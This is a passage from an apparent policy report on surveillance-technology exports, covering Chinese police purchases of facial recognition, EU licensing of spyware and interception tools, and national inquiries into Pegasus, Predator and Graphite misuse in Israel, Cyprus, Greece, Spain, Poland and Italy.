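The study is less informative about ownership. Perkins and Neumayer did not record who owned the arms companies, and they measured commercial interest as total trade with the buyer as a share of the exporter's economy. This doesn't measure how much the exporter's arms industry depended on foreign sales. Under the theory in the previous section, it is that dependence that should reduce a state's willingness to exercise control. All four exporters also had large domestic arms industries, so the study cannot show how a state without one would have behaved.

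### Chinese police and facial recognition

Export figures cannot measure misuse by the home state. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied China, where local police buy facial-recognition software from Chinese companies. They matched 7,837 such companies to almost three million government contracts and identified 28,023 contracts with police and other public-security bodies. Their data on unrest came from a database of events extracted from news reports. It contained 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

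Police in a prefecture, the level of government below the province, bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest there. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. On its own, this doesn't show that unrest caused the purchases. A fast-growing city, for example, might have both more protests and more money for its police.

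To separate the two, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather in the street, but it gives the police no direct reason to buy software. They took 18 weather measures and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China that day. Then they estimated how purchases responded to the part of unrest these combinations predicted. The effect was larger than before, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The method fails if weather affects police purchases in some other way, for instance by damaging the local economy, but controlling for local income and government revenue hardly changed the result.

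It is harder to establish whether the software then reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how places with different amounts of police AI responded to weather that usually increases unrest. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect well-run or technologically advanced local governments. However, the estimate is fairly imprecise, and officials still decided how much police AI each place had.

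The purchases also helped the companies. Beraja and colleagues followed each firm before and after its first public-security contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, the firms produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing faster than others before they won the contracts.

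Firms with police contracts gained almost 10 more products than firms whose first contracts came from other public bodies in similar places, which suggests that not just any government contract in a tense area would have had this effect. That difference fell to four products and was no longer statistically significant once Beraja and colleagues allowed for firm size and contract value. It was significant, however, when they used the weather to predict unrest. Firms with police contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, but the researchers found only 176 export deals in all.

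These results are relevant to misuse by the home state because the state was the customer. Chinese authorities already had both knowledge of the technology and power over the companies. They used the technology to reduce unrest, and the companies did better as a result, so both had a reason to continue. More control over the producers would not have protected the people the police were watching. The evidence of abuse is indirect, though, because Beraja and colleagues did not observe whom the police identified or detained, and only about a quarter of the events they counted were protests.

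They also had no comparison with a country that lacks such an industry. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) provide part of that comparison in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI, and more likely to buy it from China, especially after unrest at home. A government can therefore watch its critics without owning or hosting a producer.

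In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues reported no such bias towards autocracies in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced technologies from China. American export rules might explain the difference, but so might prices, or a preference among autocrats for a supplier that is unlikely to cut them off. Imports of Chinese AI also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. The technology may have weakened those institutions, or governments that were already becoming more repressive may have sought it out.

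### Who buys spyware

Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, listed governments that bought spyware or digital forensics tools from commercial firms. Digital forensics tools extract data from a phone that the police physically hold. Between 2011 and 2023, at least 74 governments bought spyware or forensics tools, including 44 autocracies and 30 democracies.

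Feldstein and Kot conclude that autocracies are much more likely than democracies to buy these tools, but that conclusion depends on how many countries of each type there are. If there were 90 of each, 49 percent of autocracies and 33 percent of democracies would be buyers. If there were 110 autocracies and 75 democracies, 40 percent of each would be. A purchase also doesn't prove abuse, since police in a democracy may use forensics tools on a suspect's phone with a judge's approval.

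Israel is the most important home state in the inventory. Of the 74 governments, 56 (about 76 percent) bought from firms based in Israel or connected to it. This looks like the concentration that gives a state a chokepoint in Farrell and Newman's theory. But "connected to" Israel covers several of the meanings of "domestic" separated in the Larkmoor example. Feldstein and Kot include Cytrox, for example, which belongs to a group with an Israeli founder and companies in Greece and Cyprus. Israel's government may have much less legal power over such a firm than over one that exports from Israel. So 56 is an upper limit on how many of these governments Israel could have cut off from a supplier through its own licensing.

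The inventory also provides some evidence on whether governments can replace one spyware vendor with another. Feldstein and Kot observed that governments moved from older suppliers, such as Germany's FinFisher and Italy's Hacking Team, to newer ones, such as NSO Group, Cytrox and Candiru. In Egypt, operators used both NSO's Pegasus and Cytrox's Predator on the same opposition politician's phone. A home state that shuts down one vendor may therefore achieve little. However, buyers may have changed suppliers because the newer products were better. Feldstein and Kot add that small vendors can't match the best spyware, so forcing an abusive government to buy from them would still be an improvement.

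The inventory's data come largely from journalists and researchers, who have concentrated on the best-known companies. Hacking Team appears often partly because a breach in 2015 exposed 400 gigabytes of its files, including customer invoices. A vendor that has never had a leak or a scandal may be missing. The inventory also doesn't show how fast the market has grown. The 2020 version listed 65 governments, but later versions aren't directly comparable because Feldstein and Kot have revised the scope and the press has covered the industry more closely.

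### When the wish for control comes first

Even with complete data, a link between ownership and control could be misleading, because states that want control may also choose to own. In a hypothetical group of 20 states, ten care a lot about misuse and stop 60 percent of it, while the other ten care little and stop 20 percent. Ownership has no effect on how much any of them stops. Eight of the states that care a lot own their surveillance industry, but only two of the others do. The owners then stop 52 percent of misuse on average and the non-owners 28 percent. A researcher who compared the two averages would wrongly attribute the difference of 24 percentage points to ownership.

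The error can also make ownership look more harmful than it is. A government that plans to spy on its critics has a good reason to want its own vendor, and many owners may be governments of this kind. Likewise, city ownership of American water utilities will look worse than it is if cities tend to own the systems that no company wanted.

Researchers can measure and adjust for a country's wealth, alliances or type of government, but it is much harder to measure how strongly a government wants to prevent misuse, or to commit it. Beraja and colleagues got around a similar problem by using the weather, which governments don't control. Ownership is harder to study this way because governments choose which companies to buy, sell or protect. A convincing estimate would need companies that changed hands for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as the bankruptcy of a foreign parent company or the death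 of a founder.

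## Export licences and market surveys of surveillance technology

Licensing files record each decision by officials to allow or stop a sale to a named buyer, whereas statistical studies have to infer what officials wanted from the pattern of sales. If hosting a producer helps a state prevent misuse by client governments, the evidence should be easiest to find in those files.

### What officials see before a sale

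Suppose another interior ministry outside the EU wants software from Larkmoor, the invented Irish firm. Larkmoor applies to the Irish licensing authority for an export licence. The application gives the product's specifications, quantity, value and intended use, and names the purchaser and the end-user, which are sometimes different organisations. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which military and dual-use items to control, recommends that governments ask for at least this information. Officials can also demand the contract and details of any safeguards built into the product, according to *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), a guide from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

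The foreign ministry also signs an end-user certificate, which identifies the user, the product and the destination. The ministry may promise in the certificate not to re-export the software or hand it to another agency, and may accept limits on how, where and by whom it is used. EU governments have agreed on model wording for certificates covering small arms, but not for those covering spyware.

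Bromley and Brockmann report that national officials have found it particularly useful to involve the foreign ministry, the intelligence agencies and the embassy in the buyer's country when assessing the risk of a sale. A small state may have no embassy there and nobody who understands the software. Under the EU's common rules on arms exports, which also cover dual-use sales to armed forces and internal security forces, officials must refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the item for internal repression or other serious violations of human rights. In April 2025 the EU extended this test to items that might "facilitate" such abuses, a useful change for software, which seldom injures anyone directly. However, the dual-use regulation only requires governments to take these rules into account. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) argues that this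 is too weak to stop sales to governments that are likely to abuse the technology.

In many countries, the exporter can challenge a licence refusal in court, and the government may then have to show that the sale risked contributing to a serious violation. This is harder to show for software than for a rifle. Switzerland made refusals easier in 2015 by requiring officials to reject exports of internet or mobile surveillance goods if there is "reason to believe" the final recipient will use them for repression.

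After delivery, officials can monitor press reports, ask their embassies for information and require the exporter to report any suspected diversion. These checks depend on somebody noticing the misuse, and they do not disable the software.

An importing state receives none of these documents about sales to other countries, so licensing gives the home state more information about those sales. But much of that information comes from a vendor and a customer who both want the sale to go ahead.

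### The control lists and the catch-all rule

Wassenaar's lists are not legally binding, and each government decides for itself which exports to approve. Since 2012 the group has added five kinds of surveillance technology to its dual-use list:

| Year added | Technology | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Mobile interception equipment | Tracks phones and intercepts calls, for example by imitating a phone mast |
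| 2013 | Internet surveillance systems | Analyse traffic on a network and map people's contacts |
| 2013 | Systems that deliver or control intrusion software | Help an operator break into a device undetected, as spyware does |
| 2019 | Communications monitoring software | Analyses data that the police have obtained from phone and internet companies |
| 2019 | Digital forensics tools | Bypass a device's lock and extract its data |

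The EU copies the Wassenaar list into its dual-use regulation, which is binding on all 27 member states, though national authorities still decide on each licence. Changes to the Wassenaar list need the consent of every participant, including Russia, and agreement has become harder since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2025 the EU for the first time added items to its own list that Wassenaar and similar groups had not adopted, according to *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025).

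Control lists lag behind products, so the 2021 version of the EU's dual-use regulation added a catch-all rule, Article 5, for unlisted surveillance tools that a buyer may use for repression. As of March 2026, Bromley and Brockmann knew of no report that a government had told an exporter to apply for a licence under this rule, or that an exporter had alerted a government to such a risk. Member states may also use Article 5 to require licences for unlisted surveillance items in general, but only five had done so by October 2024.

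The wording may be part of the reason, because the rule applies only to items specially designed for covert surveillance, and only when there are signs of an abusive purpose. The rule also relies heavily on exporters, who may lose a sale by reporting what they know. Germany's licensing authority warns exporters that deliberately ignoring obvious signs may count as knowledge.

Britain has had more success with a different rule. Since 2022 its officials have been able to require a licence for unlisted items that may go to the military, police or intelligence services of an embargoed destination. Britain has added China to those destinations. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that the government had used this rule on several types of surveillance technology. The rule depends mainly on who the buyer is, which officials can check more easily than what the buyer intends.

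### Where the companies are

A state can license only the companies within its jurisdiction. Bromley and Maletta therefore mapped the makers of surveillance tools by the location of their main production facilities, where export law is most likely to apply. They found 188 companies in 31 states, and 65 percent of the companies were in seven of those states: China, Germany, Israel, Italy, Russia, Britain and the United States.

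| | All surveillance companies | Spyware companies only |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 188 in 31 states | 43 in 18 states |
| Europe | 51% | 44% |
| Americas | 22% | 2% |
| Middle East | 13% | 33% |
| Asia and Oceania | 13% | 21% |
| In states that have pledged to prevent abusive exports | 68% | 47% |

The pledging states are the 43 that belong to the EU or have signed at least one of three voluntary agreements, such as the Pall Mall code. They host 68 percent of the companies, which suggests that a fairly small coalition could control most of the market. The share is lower for spyware. Adding up the country figures puts only 20 of the 43 spyware companies, or 47 percent, in pledging states. Of the other 23, Israel has 11 and India five.

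Many more states have the legal means to control exports than have promised to use them against abuse. States that apply the Wassenaar dual-use list host 95 percent of the companies. Russia, which hosts 11 companies, is one of these states, so applying the list is no sign that a government cares about human rights abroad.

These are counts of companies, not sales, and one successful vendor may matter more than ten small ones. The map probably also omits companies in China and Russia, for which there are fewer sources. Bromley and Maletta drew partly on earlier surveys, including the 2024 edition of *Mythical Beasts*, a study of the spyware market by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. A second edition (Messieh 2025) examined how the market changed over the following year.

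A surveillance company's owners can be based in a different country from the one that licenses its exports. Circles exports from Bulgaria and is affiliated with Israel's NSO Group. An American private equity firm reportedly took control of both companies in 2014, in a deal worth $250 million. According to Human Rights Watch, Bulgarian records show that Circles is allowed to export from the country until 2028. Bulgaria could license Circles' exports even when its owners were American, just as Ireland can license Larkmoor's under a Canadian owner.

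### Where the veto stops

Larkmoor wouldn't need a licence to send its software to a company in another EU country. The EU requires licences for internal transfers only for a short list of highly sensitive items, and none of the five surveillance categories is on it. If the recipient then wanted to export the software from the EU, its own government would decide whether to license the export. Member states share information on approvals and refusals, partly to stop an exporter refused in one country from trying another, but they may still judge the same risk differently.

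Cloud services are a more fundamental problem. Suppose Larkmoor kept the software on its rented German servers and let the foreign ministry log in. Governments disagree about who the exporter would be, which step would require a licence, and whether using software without downloading it counts as an export. Licensing rules may therefore miss customers who depend on the producer's machines, even though a home state could cut them off most easily. The rules may also miss hackers who break into a target's accounts for a paying government, since no controlled item has to cross a border. Germany has partly addressed services by controlling technical support for exported surveillance tools.

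Some products fall outside the technical definitions. At least 15 companies in the EU make digital forensics tools, but member states reported only two licences or applications for them in 2021 and 2022. Bromley and Maletta suggest that many of the tools may not meet the thresholds on the control list. The Swedish company MSAB sells equipment that can bypass a phone's lock and copy its messages, photos and passwords. Sweden's licensing authority said that such tools may escape the controls because they are not "specially designed" for covert surveillance. Trade data show exports to India every year from 2023, although Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that Indian authorities had abused these products.

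Facial recognition is also mostly outside the controls, since the lists mainly cover covert tools. In 2016 the European Commission proposed covering biometric technology, but industry and some member states resisted. The Commission's 2024 guidelines mention facial recognition as something Article 5 might cover, but governments have rarely used the article so far.

Sales through resellers are also harder to control. The EU's human rights criteria apply to exports to armed forces, internal security forces and similar bodies, so officials may assess a sale to a private company differently, even if that company works for a government. The application should still name the final user, but a vendor selling through a reseller may know less about that user.

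Finally, a company can move work abroad. After Wassenaar states agreed to control intrusion software, FinFisher, the maker of the FinSpy spyware, reportedly moved that work to offices in non-member countries. A company can also operate across several jurisdictions from the start. When the United States blacklisted the Intellexa spyware group in 2023, it named companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia.

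Other companies accepted the controls and stayed. One European maker of internet surveillance systems saw advantages in them, including possibly more political and economic support from its government. This attitude helps compliance, but it also fits the theory of regulatory capture. A government that gets to know an exporter through licensing may become its supporter, and so less willing to refuse it a licence.

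### How often governments refuse

The EU's licensing statistics give some idea of that willingness. Bromley and Maletta compiled the totals up to 2022, and those for 2023 and 2024 come from the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026).

| Year | Licences for surveillance items | Refusals | Refusals as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 115 | No data | – |
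| 2016 | 139 | 17 | 11% |
| 2017 | 192 | 34 | 15% |
| 2018 | 160 | No data | – |
| 2019 | 44 | 81 | 65% |
| 2020 | 37 | 32 | 46% |
| 2021 | 115 | 35 | 23% |
| 2022 | 288 (applications) | 37 | 13% (of applications) |
| 2023 | 330 | 20 | 6% |
| 2024 | 293 | 13 | 4% |

The share refused is refusals divided by the sum of licences and refusals. For 2017 that is 34 ÷ (192 + 34), or 15 percent, and for 2021 it is 35 ÷ (115 + 35), or 23 percent. The 2017 figures can also be split by technology. Officials refused about 11 percent of exports of mobile interception equipment (20 refusals against 168 licences) but 45 percent of exports related to intrusion software (13 against 16). At least in that year, European governments were not automatically approving sales in the category that includes spyware. Some of the intrusion software items may have been tools for testing a network's security, though, so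 the 45 percent is not a refusal rate for spyware alone.

All these percentages are rough. Only 14 member states supplied data for 2022 and for 2023. The 2022 figure counts applications, including those officials later refused, whereas earlier years count licences. The refusals may also include items outside the listed categories. The 2019 figures make this a serious possibility, because it would be odd for governments to refuse almost twice as many exports as they approved and then return to a much lower rate within two years. A single licence can also cover anything from a small upgrade to a national interception system.

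The decline since 2021 is therefore hard to interpret. Officials may have become more lenient, or exporters may have learned which customers to avoid and stopped applying for licences to sell to them. In the second case, a low refusal rate would indicate effective control. For comparison, EU governments reported 487 refusals of other dual-use exports in 2024 and 18,549 individual licences, a refusal rate of about 2.6 percent. They still seem to treat surveillance technology slightly more strictly than other goods.

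Outsiders can't check individual licensing decisions, because the EU publishes the types of technology and the destinations separately. They can see that companies applied to export intrusion software and that someone applied to export to a particular country, but not whether these were the same application. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these items that combining the data could identify them. Human Rights Watch replies that the regulation requires the combined data, which include no company names. The European Commission (2026) has since launched an evaluation of the whole regulation.

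Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests to all 27 EU member states. Seven supplied data. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, refused or did not answer. The replies show that Bulgaria licensed exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, after researchers had documented Azerbaijani surveillance of journalists and activists. Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023, although Rwandan authorities had used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The Polish ministry replied that several agencies had examined the sale and identified no risk to human rights.

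Neither case proves misuse, because the records do not identify the products or show what the buyers did with them. But the Rwandan sale suggests that access to information should not be treated as control. Polish officials approved the export application even though they had the power to refuse it and the Rwandan government's abuses were on public record. Greece has also admitted licensing the export of Intellexa's Predator spyware to Madagascar.

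The 269 refusals in the table are good evidence that European home states have a veto and sometimes use it, but much weaker evidence that the veto reduced misuse. A refused ministry may have bought an equivalent product from Israel or India, or may have given up, and an approved ministry may have used its purchase only against criminals. Finding out would require tracking customers after the licensing decision, which the EU's statistics don't do.

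## Spyware inquiries in producing and importing countries

Licensing records contain little about what a buyer does with spyware after delivery. Parliaments, courts and oversight bodies have tried to find out, usually after a scandal. Their inquiries make it possible to compare states that hosted a vendor with states that only imported the product. If hosting a vendor helps a state control misuse, investigators in host states should have obtained better evidence and held more people to account.

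### What the European Parliament could find out

The European Parliament's inquiry covered the most countries and led to its *Report of the investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2023). The Parliament set up the inquiry committee, PEGA, in March 2022, after journalists had published findings based on a list of about 50,000 phone numbers that Pegasus operators may have targeted. PEGA heard experts and victims, and its members visited Israel, Poland, Greece, Cyprus, Hungary and Spain, according to the Parliament's *Pegasus spyware inquiry* (2023).

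PEGA had poor access to official records. National authorities told it little or nothing about what spyware they had bought or how they used it, and several governments argued that national security put the matter outside EU law. Vendors and the states that license them, mainly Israel, did not disclose their customers. NSO Group said it had sold Pegasus in 14 EU countries and ended its contracts with two, which it would not name. Many people assume these were Poland and Hungary.

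The report therefore relies heavily on press investigations, testimony, and tests of victims' phones by Amnesty International and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. These sources are fairly good evidence of who was targeted and how the authorities responded, but they rarely prove who operated the spyware.

NSO's compliance chief told PEGA that the company investigates misuse only when whistleblowers or the media report it. A home state that relies on such a vendor for information may learn of abuses no sooner than the public does.

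### Israel's licences and its police

NSO needs Israel's permission to export Pegasus, and needed it even under the American owners it had until 2019. Some evidence suggests that Israel used this power for diplomacy. In November 2016 Poland's prime minister and foreign minister dined at the home of Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister. Poland acquired Pegasus in 2017, after further meetings between the two countries' leaders. In January 2020 NSO reportedly offered Pegasus to Greece for €50 million as a deal between the two governments, with Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, helping to install it. The parties later dropped the plan. According to some of PEGA's sources, Cyprus received Israeli surveillance products in return for making it easy for Israeli companies to get export licences there.

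None of this proves that Israel exchanged a licence for a favour. Leaders meet for many reasons, the accounts come mostly from journalists, and the licensing files are secret. The Greek offer is the most revealing, because a state whose intelligence service helps to deliver a product isn't an impartial judge of whether the customer will abuse it. Vendors could also evade Israel's veto. The Israeli vendor QuaDream reportedly avoided Israeli export controls by selling through a company in Cyprus.

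Israel has also investigated spyware use at home. In early 2022 the newspaper Calcalist reported that Israeli police had used Pegasus against citizens without proper warrants. The attorney general appointed an inquiry team on 31 January and ordered the police to stop using spyware in the meantime, according to Lawfare's *Stay Calm and Proceed With Caution*. Amit Merari, a deputy attorney general, led the team, which also included two former officials of Shin Bet, the domestic security service.

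The team had exceptional access. It analysed police logs and could examine NSO's internal system, with technical help from Mossad and Shin Bet, Israel National News reported. Three weeks after its appointment, it announced no sign that the police had used Pegasus without a warrant against anyone on the newspaper's list. Its final report in August was more critical. According to Calcalist's *Marari report*, the team found that the police had illegally extracted information from phones and that supervision had failed. Calcalist presented this as confirmation of its own main findings.

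The team's closeness to the state made this access possible but weakened confidence in the result. According to Lawfare, all the team's members had ties to the police or other parts of government, and a parliamentary subcommittee followed up the recommendations behind closed doors. In July 2023 the justice minister announced a new commission under Moshe Drori, a retired judge. Drori was known for supporting the government's plans to overhaul the judiciary, according to law.co.il's *Israeli Government To Establish an Investigative Commission on Police Use of Spyware* (2023), so the new commission was unlikely to settle doubts about independence.

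### Intellexa in Cyprus and Greece

Tal Dilian, a former Israeli officer, founded Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware. He first worked from Cyprus. In August 2019 he showed a Forbes reporter a van worth about €9 million that could hack phones up to 500 metres away.

The interview prompted a Cypriot investigation, and because Dilian's company WiSpear was in the country, the police could seize the van and its equipment. Investigators found that WiSpear had also installed antennas at Larnaca airport, supposedly to improve the Wi-Fi. The antennas had collected data from about 9.5 million devices.

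This was better physical evidence than most spyware investigators get, but the penalties were light. The attorney general dropped the charges against Dilian and two employees, for reasons that remain classified. WiSpear pleaded guilty to 42 charges, and a court fined it €76,000 after finding that it had not intended to hack anyone or identify individuals. The data protection commissioner fined it another €925,000. Together the fines equaled about a ninth of the van's value. Cypriot authorities had reportedly been among Dilian's customers.

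Dilian then moved Intellexa's operations to Greece. In 2021 somebody infected the phone of Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, with Predator and tried to infect the phone of Nikos Androulakis, a member of the European Parliament who was running to lead the opposition party PASOK. Citizen Lab identified the attack on Koukakis, and the European Parliament's IT staff identified the one on Androulakis. The operators targeted more than 90 politicians, journalists, business leaders and officers between 2020 and 2022, according to Courthouse News.

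The Greek intelligence service, which reports to the prime minister, had also wiretapped Koukakis and Androulakis by conventional means. The government admitted this in August 2022 but has always denied buying or using Predator. The head of the service resigned, as did the prime minister's nephew, who had handled the government's contacts with it.

The case of Artemis Seaford, a former manager at Meta, suggests a link between the wiretaps and the spyware. While the intelligence service was listening to Seaford's phone, Seaford received a text message asking to confirm a vaccination appointment. The message gave accurate details of the appointment and came within minutes of the genuine messages, but its link installed Predator. PEGA inferred that the sender could read Seaford's messages, as the intelligence service could. This is strong circumstantial evidence of a link, although it doesn't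 identify the sender.

Several Greek bodies investigated, with very different results:

- The National Transparency Authority, which is not independent of the government, found that neither the intelligence service nor the ministry responsible for the police had bought Predator. Its inspectors seized no servers and did not check Intellexa's bank accounts. They gave their report to the intelligence service for approval before releasing it.
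- A parliamentary committee with a government majority finished in about five weeks. It rejected several of the opposition's witnesses and classified some 5,500 pages of documents.
- The data protection authority inspected Intellexa's premises and fined the company €50,000 for failing to cooperate, after which Intellexa handed over documents. The authority also traced 300 text messages connected with Predator to about 100 devices.
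- The communications privacy authority confirmed wiretaps by checking telephone companies' records. In January 2023 Greece's chief prosecutor issued an opinion that such checks were unlawful and could lead to criminal penalties.

Greece also used its export powers badly. It gave Intellexa two licences on 15 November 2021, including the one for Madagascar, and later admitted approving the export of Predator to Sudan. At the time, Greek law made it a crime to sell or possess such software. The official who signed the Madagascar licence resigned when the news came out and took a senior post in the governing party. A December 2022 law allowed Greek public authorities to buy spyware.

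The courts eventually went further than the politicians. In July 2024 the Supreme Court cleared the intelligence services and political officials of wrongdoing, according to Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026). But on 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou and the businessmen Felix Bitzios and Giannis Lavranos of unlawful access to information systems and breaches of privacy. More than 50 witnesses had testified, according to Media Freedom Rapid Response. The court sentenced each of them to eight years in prison, but they remain free pending appeal.

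In ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026), John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab called the ruling the first to sentence an executive of a spyware company to prison. Dilian rejects the verdict. The Press Project's *Predator wiretapping trial* reports that the judge also sent the case file to prosecutors, who may investigate the four defendants and six others for espionage. So far Greece has convicted people who supplied the spyware but hasn't established who chose the targets.

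### Spain's unanswered requests

Spain's investigators, by contrast, were dealing with a foreign vendor. In 2022 the Spanish government disclosed that somebody had used Pegasus on the phones of the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and three ministers. José Luis Calama, a judge at the National Court, opened an investigation. In June 2022 he sent Israel a formal request for information about the software and wanted to travel there to question NSO's chief executive, according to The Times of Israel's *Spain closes probe into Pegasus spyware over Israel’s ‘complete lack of cooperation’*.

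Israel did not reply, and Calama closed the case in July 2023. He reopened it in April 2024, after French officials shared information about similar attacks on French politicians, journalists and lawyers. He closed it again on 22 January 2026. By then Israel had ignored five requests according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, or four according to Ara's *The courts will not investigate the spying on Pedro Sánchez with Pegasus*. Calama had found evidence of crimes but could not attribute them to anyone. The Diplomat in Spain's *The National Court dismisses the 'Pegasus case' for the second time* (2026) reports that the case could resume if Israel answers, which he considered unlikely.

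The contrast with the Israeli police inquiry is probably the best evidence in favour of hosting. Merari's team examined NSO's system and reported its first findings within three weeks, whereas Calama waited more than three and a half years and got nothing from the company. However, Merari's team could also read the logs of the Israeli police, the suspected operator. NSO's records alone might not have identified whoever attacked the Spanish ministers.

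The Spanish case also suggests that a home state's control does not protect everyone. Israel had the legal power to obtain information from NSO but chose not to use it for a foreign court. It has not explained why. One possible reason is that an answer could have exposed a client government to prosecution and embarrassed Israel, which had licensed the sale.

### Poland before and after a change of government

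Most of the evidence in the Polish case was in Poland. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau bought Pegasus through a Warsaw company with 25 million złoty from a justice ministry fund for victims of crime, although by law only the state budget may finance the bureau's operations. State auditors found the payment in 2018, but the government, led by the Law and Justice party (PiS), denied the purchase until January 2022.

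The best-known target was Krzysztof Brejza, a senator who ran the largest opposition party's campaign in the 2019 parliamentary election. Pegasus operators attacked his phone 33 times between April and October of that year. State television broadcast altered versions of text messages allegedly stolen from it. Other targets included a lawyer for the opposition leader and a prosecutor investigating plans for a postal vote. None of the three had been charged with a crime.

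Surveillance in Poland normally needs a judge's approval, but this offered little protection. Judges saw only what the security services chose to submit, which sometimes did not include the target's name. According to testimony to PEGA, the services could also wait for a weekend when a sympathetic judge was on call.

The Senate, where PiS had no majority, opened an inquiry in 2022. It could not compel witnesses to testify, and officials refused to cooperate. A former head of the audit office gave it two invoices for the purchase of Pegasus. The inquiry concluded that the purchase was illegal and that the use of Pegasus had made the 2019 election unfair, according to The Record's *Polish Senate investigation recommends potential criminal charges for politicians*. It asked prosecutors to consider charges, but the prosecutor-general was also the justice minister, whose ministry had paid for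 Pegasus.

After a new government took office in December 2023, the lower house, which can summon witnesses, set up its own commission. In July 2024 the commission asked prosecutors to consider charges over the use of the victims' fund. Polskie Radio (2025) reported that a former interior minister and his deputy refused to testify in March 2025 because the Constitutional Tribunal had declared the inquiry unconstitutional. In February 2026 prosecutors charged former security chiefs over the use of Pegasus, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland charges former security chiefs over use of Pegasus spyware* (2026). One of those charged, former military counterintelligence head Maciej Materka, denies the charges. The PiS government argued that Poland needed Pegasus to fight crime and protect national security.

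These are charges, not convictions, and the commission's chair belongs to a party in the governing coalition, so a partisan motive is possible. Still, Polish investigators reached the stage of charges without any known help from Israel. They had invoices, bank transfers and witnesses, and after 2023 they also had a government willing to use this evidence.

### Italy and Paragon

Italy's intelligence agencies used Graphite, spyware from the Israeli company Paragon. Their contract explicitly prohibited its use against journalists and human rights activists, according to L'Indipendente's *Attivisti sorvegliati e giornalisti spiati dallo Stato italiano* (2025). In early 2025, evidence from Meta suggested that Graphite had been used on Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the news site Fanpage. Meta's messaging service WhatsApp has also sued NSO in an American court.

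In February 2025, the government told parliament that everything it had not yet published about Paragon was classified (ANSA, *Govt 'has already provided all Paragon declassified info'*, 2025). That left closer scrutiny to COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. COPASIR held hearings, visited the agencies' offices, and checked documents and the use of Graphite, whereas PEGA never had that kind of access to an agency.

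COPASIR did not establish who had attacked the editor's phone. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware raises more questions* (2025) questions whether the committee relied too much on what the software's screens displayed. The concern is reasonable, because an inspector who can't examine the underlying data has to trust the system under investigation.

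As a further check, Paragon offered to examine the logs of the agencies' Graphite systems to determine whether the agencies had targeted Cancellato. The agencies refused, calling the check invasive, impossible to verify and incompatible with national security, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Their objection is understandable, since a foreign company would have seen records of secret operations, but the refusal left the main allegation unresolved.

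Both sides claim to have ended the contract. Paragon says it ended it because of suspected misuse beyond the agreed conditions, in a statement quoted in LaPresse's *Spyware case, Paragon* (2025). COPASIR's report attributes the decision to the Italian agencies. If Paragon's account is right, a foreign vendor did more to enforce the contract than the Italian government did, though the surveillance may have continued without Graphite.

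Italy, home to RCS Lab and formerly to Hacking Team, could have bought spyware from an Italian firm. The Greek intelligence service reportedly bought a wiretapping system from RCS Lab in 2021. Italian agencies might have been less worried about letting an Italian vendor see their logs, but a vendor that depends on the Italian state for orders and export licences would have had good reason not to ask for them.

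### Where hosting helped

| Country | Role | Suspected misuse | Evidence obtained | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Home state | By its own police | Police logs, access to NSO's system | Police use suspended during the inquiry |
| Cyprus | Home state | By the vendor itself | Seized van and equipment | Fines of about €1 million |
| Greece | Home state | By an unidentified operator, possibly the state | Wiretap records, company documents, testimony | Two resignations, a €50,000 fine, four convictions under appeal |
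| Spain | Importer | By an unidentified operator | Evidence of crimes, nothing from NSO | None |
| Poland | Importer | By its own government | Invoices, bank transfers, testimony | Charges against former security chiefs |
| Italy | Importer of Graphite, home to other vendors | By its own agencies | Contract, checks at the agencies | Contract ended |

Investigators in all three home states obtained evidence from the vendor. In the importing states, Calama tried to do the same and failed, while Italy's agencies turned down an offer. Hosting the vendor therefore helped investigators when the evidence was on its premises. Hosting mattered much less when a government had spied on its own citizens with an imported product, because the buyer had the invoices, the warrants and often the logs.

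Hosting spyware producers did not help states discover the misuse, and no licensing authority reported it in any of these cases. Journalists exposed misuse by the police in Israel and prompted the investigation in Cyprus, while Citizen Lab and the European Parliament's technicians found the attacks in Greece.

The link between evidence and punishment is also weak. Cyprus had the van but let the individuals go, while Poland has charged senior officials despite having no vendor to search. Only Greece has convicted anyone, and those convicted came from the private sector. Six cases can't establish a rule, especially since all of them became public scandals. The table would therefore omit any case in which a home state quietly stopped an abusive client.

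### Are weak courts to blame?

A supporter of domestic control could reply that the problem in Greece and Cyprus is weak institutions, and that a country with independent courts would have better control over a vendor based there.

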